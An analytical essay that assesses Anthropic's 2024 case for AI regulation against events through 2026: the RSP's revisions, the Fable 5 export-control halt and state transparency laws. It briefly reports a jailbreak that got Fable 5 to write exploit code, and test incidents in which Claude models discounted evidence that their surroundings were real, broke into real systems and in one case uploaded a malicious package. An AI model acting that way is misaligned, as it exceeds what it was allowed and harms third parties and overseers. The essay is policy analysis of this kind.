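In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0 of the RSP, explains why it is so hard to tell whether a danger has arrived. He says Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a lot of effort, including a well-funded randomised trial whose results had yet to appear.

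Karnofsky calls the space between these two positions a "grey zone". He expects it to be wide and companies to spend a long time in it. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that a model would cross early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough for calls for global action to have a realistic chance.

Whether the biological forecast was right therefore depends on what counts as the danger arriving. If it is enough that a developer can no longer rule the danger out, it arrived in May 2025, two months before the earliest date Amodei gave the Senate. If someone must first show that the risk is high, it had not arrived by early 2026.

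The grey zone strengthens Anthropic's case for legislating early, because a government that waits for proof could spend years exposed to a risk that nobody can measure. But it also weakens the case for any particular deadline. A legislator who asked for proof of the biological danger in April 2026, when the eighteen months ended, would not have received any. The post might have persuaded more sceptics, and held up better, if Anthropic had warned that proof might not come in time.

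### Claude Mythos Preview and the test intrusions

The evidence on cyber risk is much clearer. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) credits Mythos Preview with finding thousands of vulnerabilities across all the major operating systems and web browsers. It also cites Logan Graham, Anthropic's head of safety testing, who predicted that other leading developers would reach similar ability within six to eighteen months. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Anthropic gave roughly fifty companies access to the model, and the White House opposed its plan to extend access to 120, partly on security grounds. The National Security Agency used the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

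Anthropic predicted in October 2024 that the next generation of models would be better at cyber offence because they would be able to plan long, multi-step tasks. Mythos Preview appeared 33 months after the Senate testimony, within the period Amodei had forecast. But he had put biology first and said only that he suspected similar misuse was possible in other fields. The danger from cyberattacks came first, and Anthropic's October 2024 policy had no capability threshold for them.

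Finding vulnerabilities is also different from causing a catastrophe. Defenders used Mythos Preview first, and *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) notes that organisations such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks could find and repair faults in their software before attackers exploited them. On 9 June, about two months after announcing the preview, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. According to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), it was the first generally available model of a class that the company had initially considered too dangerous to release.

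Later that summer, models broke into real computer systems without anyone intending them to. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026. In each case, staff were testing a Claude model's hacking skills and had told it that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

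The four incidents are small examples of the "accidental or autonomous behavior" in the October post, for which Anthropic had offered no measurements. The incidents began with human error, and the models did the kind of work their testers had asked for, but on the wrong targets. Still, the incidents show that three months after the deadline, models could break into systems outside a test, and their developer could lose track of which systems they were breaking into.

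### Slow legislatures and changing politics

A deadline for legislation also depends on how much time the law must leave for preparation. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think software defenders may have needed only a few weeks' warning before a model like Mythos became widely available. Vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting new pathogens take far longer to prepare, so governments may need to start work on the biological danger sooner even if it arrives later than the cyber danger. Anthropic gave one date for both. Its proposed law dealt only with developers, so it would not have produced vaccines or stockpiles even if governments had met the deadline.

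Anthropic's doubts about Congress were justified. Congress had passed no law of the kind Anthropic wanted by April 2026, and in July Leicht and Phillips-Robins still considered a major AI bill unlikely before the end of the year. California did pass such a law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, so Anthropic was sensible to treat the states as a backstop.

The political opportunity in Washington disappeared well before the eighteen months were up. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, less than three months after the post. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". Platformer noted that in spring 2026, administration officials were still pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills.

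Mythos Preview then revived the opportunity for regulation. By May 2026 the administration was discussing formal government review of new models before release, an idea its officials had mocked. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their new models. Even Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, conceded that the cyber risks were "more on the real side". A visible danger did more to interest the government in regulation than two years of forecasts had. This favours the sceptics who wanted to wait for evidence, provided governments act well once they have it. The administration's first major intervention came in June.

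### The halt to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. A week later, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. The public version, Fable 5, had safeguards that blocked a wide range of cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

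On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even if that person was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

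The concern turned out to be a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the fault. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. Every model the company tested could also write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could check it.

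The government did not publish a competing analysis when it acted. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was needed, S&P Global (2026) reported.

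The legal grounds were unusual. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department relied on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on its power to require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it knew of no precedent for restricting every foreign person in the world on that basis. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and a bill to extend its powers to remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

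The department lifted its controls in stages. On 26 June it allowed a list of trusted organisations, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. Four days later it withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* says the department strong-armed Anthropic into changing its safety protocols.

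### Was this the knee-jerk regulation Anthropic had predicted?

The June order largely fits Anthropic's description of knee-jerk rules that hamper progress without preventing the risks. The government acted quickly, in private and without a published standard. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the order did little to improve security, since attackers could get the same help elsewhere. The order also took a defensive tool away from people who were using it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies.

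But Anthropic's argument was about legislatures that pass bad laws in a panic after a disaster. Here there had been no disaster, Congress passed nothing, and the controls lasted eighteen days, whereas a bad statute could last for decades. The episode supports the narrower claim that officials without an agreed procedure will use whatever power is available when something alarms them.

Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the company had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The criticism has some basis, since Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous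 models two days before it blocked Anthropic's. But Thierer did not defend the order. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* records that he and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute wrote that unexplained export controls would make companies slow to release new models.

Politics may also have played a part. The administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, after the company refused to let the Pentagon put its models to "all lawful use". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports speculation that the government was singling the company out. But according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, officials also held back the public release of OpenAI's latest model over similar cyber risks, which suggests they were worried about the technology too.

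### Would an earlier law have prevented it?

The transparency mandate that Anthropic proposed in October 2024 would probably not have prevented the halt. California already had such a law in SB 53. The federal government knew a good deal about Fable 5, because it had helped test the safeguards before launch, along with the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations. But the government had no rule for deciding what to do when someone reported a weakness. A duty to publish policies and test results would not have created such a rule or changed the Commerce Department's export powers.

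When Trump revoked Biden's executive order, he had also ended a scheme for the department to collect developers' test results. Early action therefore gave little protection when a new president could revoke it, and a statute would have been harder to remove.

A law with a procedure for withdrawing models might have made more difference. Suppose Congress had allowed the government to recall a model only if a jailbreak gave users a dangerous ability they could not get from other available models. Officials would then have had to compare Fable 5 with its competitors before acting. They would have had no grounds for a recall if they had found what Anthropic found, but they could have shown a court anything worse.

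Nobody had agreed on such a standard by June 2026. After the halt, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can discover it. The October post had left room for such standards, but Anthropic had not asked for them.

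Even a good recall procedure would have worked only if officials had used it. Unless Congress also limited the export powers, the Commerce Department could still have sent its letter without publishing evidence or getting other agencies' consent. Kessler did not seem eager to give up that power. He told the House committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security, and that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process.

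## Can a company's own safety policy serve as the model for a law?

By December 2026, Anthropic had operated its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) for more than three years and published nine versions of it. The company's claim that the policy was a good prototype for a law has held up only in part. The RSP led Anthropic to build safeguards it probably would not have built otherwise, and California, New York and the European Union have since required developers to publish similar policies. But in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the policy's central promise, to stop developing or releasing a model if the necessary safeguards were not ready.

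### What the policy achieved

The best evidence for the RSP is Anthropic's work on jailbreaks. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's models resist attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without a policy very much like the RSP. Researchers prioritized classifiers largely because the ASL-3 standard required models to resist such attempts.

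Besides building the classifiers, Anthropic needed engineers to fit them into its products without making those products slow or expensive. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide which customers to exempt, and make sure that partner companies offering Claude ran the same filters. These people reported to different managers and had other priorities. Karnofsky thinks the effort would probably have failed if Anthropic had not publicly declared the goal of making its models hard to jailbreak, because so many things had to go right.

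Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the standard had proved feasible at a reasonable cost. It is less clear how much safer the standard made the public, and Karnofsky himself is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. One reader who replied to his essay believed that about ten hours' work could jailbreak basically any model, which would hardly delay someone planning a biological attack. The reader said they had spent only about five hours on the question. Most of the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues also had little difficulty with safeguards, though they used models from several companies.

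When it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also published a report explaining why it thought its safeguards met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that writing it showed the company where its case was weakest. Later, when someone proposed changing a classifier or exempting a customer, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next update. This supports the transparency mandate in the October post, since having to explain a change made staff reluctant to weaken a safeguard even though they were free to do so. But many people at Anthropic cared about the explanation, whereas Brook, the imaginary developer with the one-page policy, might not mind giving a poor one.

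OpenAI and Google DeepMind also followed Anthropic's example, adopting similar frameworks within months of the first RSP. Some companies now run their own classifiers for biological weapons. Eleven other companies had a framework by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI.

Karnofsky had hoped that governments would build on these policies. He finds that the most promising legislation consists largely of requiring companies to have such a policy, and that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about whether companies can adopt a practice without slowing the industry down, so it is much easier to get them to require what developers already do. If he is right, a company's working safeguards are a better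 prototype for a law than its promises. For example, a legislature could plausibly require classifiers, because several companies run them.

### Where the policy fell short

Karnofsky thinks it was good that the RSP led Anthropic to expand its security work. The RSP also led the company to concentrate on protecting model weights. Much of the effort went into limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes it slow to copy out something as large as a model. He considers these limits a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

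Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought Anthropic had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such employees, in which case the company could probably have met it without the new controls. On 14 May 2025, in the same month that it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a foreign state. Until then, the footnote had explicitly excluded only sophisticated insiders who were working for a foreign state.

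The reason given in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is that the biological danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, and they are more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument is sensible, but the timing recalls how Alder, the imaginary developer with the forty-page policy, could avoid a breach by changing its policy just before a release.

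Anthropic had also found problems with its tests when it reviewed the first year of the RSP. Staff had finished some evaluations late and had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. The first RSP also called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, so that a test would give warning well before a model became dangerous. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish this margin. Anthropic (2026) explained in its public record of policy changes that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence, and it dropped the figure from the second version. If a legislature had copied the first RSP, it would have required every developer to demonstrate a safety margin that Anthropic itself could not predict with confidence.

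Outside critics wanted the policy to be more precise. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared the first RSP with the British government's guidance on scaling AI responsibly and called for risk thresholds that outsiders could verify. A law would need such thresholds even more than a company's policy does, because a court cannot easily decide whether a model "significantly" helps someone make a weapon. Yet Anthropic's experience with the sixfold margin shows that a precise requirement can be unworkable. The company responded by making its requirements more general, which kept them workable but gave outsiders less to check.

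### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic gave its reasons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The risk to society depends on what all frontier developers do. If one paused development to build safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

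Karnofsky doubts that an agreement among the companies would help, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity. An agreement could help in a prisoner's dilemma, where every company would rather all slow down than all race, and each needs only assurance that the others will slow down too.

This argument is convenient for Anthropic, which earns its money at the frontier, and it assumes the world is safer with Anthropic there. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger that might have moved governments to act. Karnofsky expects the opposite as long as companies can prove neither safety nor danger. He thinks a pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors recruit staff and raise money.

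Anthropic then divided its safeguards into those it would adopt whatever its competitors did and those it recommended for the whole industry.

| Dangerous ability | What Anthropic will do alone | What it thinks every frontier developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
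| Helping expert-backed teams make new weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Apply equally strong protections to more uses, and brief policymakers on the likeliest threats | The same for well-funded teams, probably with security against state-level thieves |
| Sabotage by an AI system with access to sensitive assets | Describe the system's abilities, the monitoring and the risk | The system will not make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely |
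| Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, and publish reports with outside review | State-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

The third column is close to what readers of the old policy thought Anthropic had promised to do alone. Anthropic now says it will promote these standards but cannot commit to following them on its own. It did not weaken any protection already in place.

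To compensate, Anthropic promised to publish two new kinds of document. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated, non-binding goals against which the company grades itself. One goal was to build a method of finding jailbreaks that matched or beat the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it reached this goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. Anthropic set the target, ran the comparison and judged the result, so this is only modest evidence that voluntary goals work.

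The second document is a Risk Report, due every three to six months. It covers all of Anthropic's public models, and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than sixty pages on the danger from misaligned models in high-stakes settings. It sets out the case in numbered claims, lists ways they could be wrong, and includes Claude's review of the assessment.

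If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high but decides to go ahead, partly because its own contribution is small, it must discuss its competitors in its report and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report. An outside review is required only if the report covers a model that could dramatically speed up top-level research and the public version omits important information. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request a review.

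### The escape clauses

Anthropic had never promised to stop under all circumstances. Williams and Freund compare the exceptions in the first two versions with the approach in the third.

| Version | Normal rule | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Stop if the safeguards are not ready | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent |
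| 2.0 (October 2024) | Stop if the safeguards are not ready | A competitor has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Keep ASL-3 protections and publish plans and risks | Meet stricter standards if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if its competitors meet them |

Unlike the first exception, which covered only extraordinary events, the second covered ordinary competition. Developers often reach similar abilities within months of one another, so from October 2024 a single careless rival could have released Anthropic from its promise. Anthropic said it would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic instead begins with weaker obligations and accepts stronger ones only if its competitors do or if it is far enough ahead.

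Even under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar one. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is under control and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. Both conditions require knowledge about rivals that Anthropic will often lack. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and in the current version it writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so.

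Anthropic could have kept the old policy and invoked the exception later. Karnofsky rejected that option because staff would have had to follow two incompatible plans. He also thought that invoking the exception would teach other developers that they could drop such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient, without causing alarm.

The exception is a poor model for legislators. Anthropic needed it because the RSP bound only Anthropic. A law would also bind its domestic competitors, which removes the main reason for an exception unless a foreign developer is close behind.

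### A broken promise?

The reader who doubted Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks also accused it of breaking a promise. Anthropic employees had told this reader more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast, so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. People who predicted that Anthropic would revise the commitments away had often been dismissed and insulted. Many employees expected ASL-4 to require protecting models from state-backed hackers. The reader had argued for some time that no company could do this, and that Anthropic would change the standard before it had to meet it.

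Karnofsky answers that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if its competitors did not make similar commitments. He never regarded a pause by one company as a goal of such policies. But he concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

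He is right about the text, but the stronger reading probably benefited the company. A promise to stop sounds more responsible than most other practices, and Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for responsible practices.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to leave in place a promise it will not honour. They especially value the Risk Reports' coverage of models Anthropic uses internally, since a model can be dangerous before release. Their main worries are that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other developers will use its example to justify weakening their own policies without publishing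 anything in return. They also wanted more firm commitments that would be a small burden to Anthropic, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval before the release of the most capable models.

Informed readers, including some of Anthropic's own employees, disagreed about whether the RSP contained a promise to stop. That should concern legislators, because companies would take a statute with the same ambiguity to court.

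### The reward for finding nothing

If crossing a threshold forces a company to stop work, the company has an incentive to find that its model has not crossed it. Karnofsky saw this problem from inside Anthropic. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to build the safeguards by then without a pause that might last years, or restrictions with much the same effect. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

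Interpreting the tests required judgement, which this pressure could influence. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing the job of an entry-level researcher. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy dropped the threshold. The public lost little information in this case, because Anthropic had already published a report on the model's sabotage risk, similar to what the threshold would have required.

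Anthropic kept a higher threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, but it has rewritten the definition twice since February. In the current version's example, better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply effective compute by 9 in a year, so doubling the pace would fit two such years into one and multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. It explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement, which steady progress would not indicate.

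In May Anthropic also revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed it if it could significantly help an expert-backed team with a weapon far more harmful than COVID-19. Now the model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, but the weapon need only be about as harmful as COVID-19. Anthropic explained each of these changes, and the new definitions may be better, but it rewrote the thresholds while its own models were approaching them.

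A simple calculation shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose Alder's latest model gives an ambiguous result, and admitting that it may have crossed the threshold would mean a halt costing $2 billion. If Alder denies it, there is some chance, p, that someone will later prove the denial wrong, and Alder will then pay a penalty, F. If Alder cares only about money, it will admit the problem only when

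p × F > $2 billion

The penalty would have to exceed $20 billion if the chance of exposure were 1 in 10, and $200 billion if it were 1 in 100. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, which would not be enough even if exposure were certain. In the grey zone, where the company's own tests were inconclusive, the chance of exposure is likely to be small because it is hard to prove that the company's judgement was wrong.

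Anthropic's behaviour broadly fits this reasoning. It activated ASL-3 when it could not rule out the biological danger, and those safeguards were practical to implement. Karnofsky felt the pressure over ASL-4, where the safeguards were impractical. He expects Risk Reports to be more honest because an unwelcome conclusion no longer has such drastic consequences. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had activated another part of the policy. This may be an early sign that Karnofsky was right.

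### A law that enforces the company's own policy

Suppose a law requires every developer to follow its published policy, and Alder has promised to halt if its model crosses a biological threshold. Alder can legally avoid the halt by setting the threshold very high from the start or by changing the policy before the model is finished. It can also choose the most favourable reading of an ambiguous test, which is hard to prosecute unless Alder lies about the results. Brook never promised to halt, so it doesn't need to do any of this.

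Version 3.0 of the RSP would have been lawful under such a statute. Legislators could make late changes harder by requiring several months' notice, or by holding a company to the policy that was in force when it began to train a model. Companies would probably respond by promising less, and they could also keep their ambitious goals out of any document the state can enforce. Anthropic already has a separate framework for its legal duties, so revising the RSP need not change those duties.

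A law of this kind can still stop companies from lying about their tests and let the public compare Alder with Brook. But it cannot make a company keep a costly promise that the company is free to withdraw.

### A law that sets the threshold

If the state sets the threshold, Alder can no longer choose or change it, and it applies to Brook too. A halt may also do less harm to Alder's competitive position, because rivals that caught up while it waited would have to stop at the same point unless their safeguards were ready.

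Alder could still interpret its own test results generously, or avoid tests that might produce unfavorable ones. Outside testers with full access to the model would reduce both problems. They would still face the grey zone, so the law would have to say who bears the burden of proof. If the government had to prove that a model was dangerous, it would probably have failed to prove this for biological weapons throughout the nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3. If Alder had to prove that its model was safe enough, it would have to add safeguards on the suspicion of danger, as Anthropic did in May 2025.

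The consequences of crossing a threshold matter as much as the burden of proof. A law that goes straight from no obligations to a complete halt gives a company a strong reason to deny that it has crossed the threshold. Legislators could reduce that incentive by adding obligations in stages, starting with affordable ones such as classifiers and tighter security.

They would also need a way to change the threshold. A law that copied the October 2024 RSP would have had no threshold for cyberattacks, the danger that arrived first, and would have tied every developer to a definition of automated research that Anthropic later abandoned. A regulator could correct such mistakes faster than a legislature, but it could also make new ones. The export controls on Fable 5 showed how officials may act when they have no published standard to follow.

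Anthropic's current recommendations for the industry come close to this second kind of law. Developers would choose their own safeguards, as in the October post, and would have to make a strong argument that their models were safe. But third parties would decide which developers had to make this argument, and would have the final say on whether it was good enough. Karnofsky compares this to drug regulation and says it is the best he could offer a government that wanted to keep the risks low.

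### Two lessons from version 3.0

Version 3.0 suggests that voluntary policies need to be backed by law. Anthropic had done more than any other company to promote such policies, and it decided that it could not keep the risks low unless its competitors took similar action. Karnofsky does not believe that a policy like this would make any frontier developer slow down significantly on its own. He agrees with the statement "We can't leave this up to the companies." Williams and Freund add that Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should push harder for regulation.

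The other conclusion is that detailed commitments were a poor template for a law. Anthropic could not measure its sixfold safety margin, its staff could not agree on what its security standard required, and its models came so close to some thresholds that nobody could tell whether they had crossed them.

Amodei draws on both lessons in his June 2026 essay. His complaint about rigid lists of requirements appears in a note on the RSP, where he presents his letters on SB 1047 as attempts to deal with that problem. But in the main text he calls for binding regulation. In another note he suggests that severe biological risks may need even stricter rules, because attackers would have a large advantage over defenders.

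The two lessons are compatible if a law specifies who decides and what the consequences are, and lets someone other than the developer revise the technical details. One of Karnofsky's lessons doesn't transfer to legislation, though. He concluded that a company should set itself ambitious but achievable goals, because impossible ones distort its priorities. That is good advice for motivating staff, but a legislature has to ask how much risk the public should bear. If no developer can make a certain model safe enough, the legislature may reasonably decide that nobody should release that model yet.

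Anthropic has since slowed down, though no commitment clearly required it to. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company delayed training its next model from November 2026 to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up.

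The delay is evidence against the fear that Anthropic would never stop once it had dropped its promise, and it is at least a partial exception to Karnofsky's prediction that no frontier developer would slow down alone. But much still depends on the company's own judgement, since Anthropic chose the standard its next model had to meet and will decide in January whether the model meets it.

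## Do transparency laws change what developers do?

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, enacted most of the transparency requirement Anthropic had proposed. Large developers must now publish a safety policy, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments for each new frontier model. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that apply from 2027, and the European Union has a more demanding but voluntary code of practice. So far these rules seem to have changed what developers write more than what they do. The leading companies were already publishing safety policies, and the reports that might reveal more are confidential.

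### From the October post to SB 53

In July 2025 Anthropic turned the transparency requirement into an outline for a law. The law would cover only the largest developers, identified by some combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. Anthropic invited start-ups to suggest where to set the thresholds. Its two examples, which it had discussed internally, were annual revenue of about $100 million and annual spending of about $1 billion on research and development or capital projects.

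Each of these developers would publish a "Secure Development Framework", a policy much like the RSP. It would explain how the company assesses and reduces unreasonable risks, including those from CBRN weapons and from models that act on their own in ways nobody intended. With each new model, the developer would also publish a system card summarising its tests, their results and the safeguards. Companies could redact sensitive details. They would certify their own compliance, and lying about it would be illegal.

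In October 2024, Anthropic asked for "some mechanism" to verify what companies publish. The July outline relied on employees for this. Whistleblower laws generally protect people who report illegal conduct, so making it illegal for a company to lie in what it publishes would protect an engineer who reported that the company had never run a test it described. If no employee came forward, the company's own certificate would be the only check.

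Anthropic did not propose incident reports or audits. It also did not say how large fines should be, who would enforce the law, or what would happen when a company revised its framework. The list of risks that a framework had to cover did not include cyberattacks, which were prominent in the October post.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, and Newsom signed it three weeks later, eleven months after the October post. But Anthropic thought the bill might miss some powerful models because it selected them by the computing power used to train them. It also wanted the bill to require more detail about tests and safeguards, and to let regulators update the rules as the technology changed.

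The bill also contains several provisions that Anthropic requested for SB 1047 but did not get. It gives developers fifteen days to report an incident, excludes contractors from whistleblower protection, and penalizes developers whose documents are missing, false or ignored, or who fail to report incidents.

Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. An earlier version, included in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators later removed that requirement. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments for models they use internally, but still had to send the state confidential summaries. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*,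 an amendment to New York's RAISE Act similarly cut its maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so that a first violation can now cost $1 million and later ones $3 million.

### How the rules compare

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of its duties apply only if the developer of such a model has more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) reuse both thresholds and much of the wording.

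The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly those large enough to affect society as a whole. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to comply. Developers that do not follow the Code may show compliance in another way, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The law firm BCLP adds that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release and must report serious incidents within days.

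| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Developers of the most advanced models, if they sign |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Company disclosure statements January 2027; safety policies and audits January 2028 | AI Act duties August 2025; enforcement scheduled from August 2026 |
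| Safety policy | Published | Published, "in detail" | Published | Unredacted access for the AI Office |
| Risk assessment of each new model | Published summary | Published summary | Published summary that computers can read | Report to the AI Office |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
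| Checks on accuracy | Ban on false statements; whistleblower protection | Ban on false statements | Ban on false statements; whistleblower protection; yearly independent audit | Yearly self-assessment; scrutiny by the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

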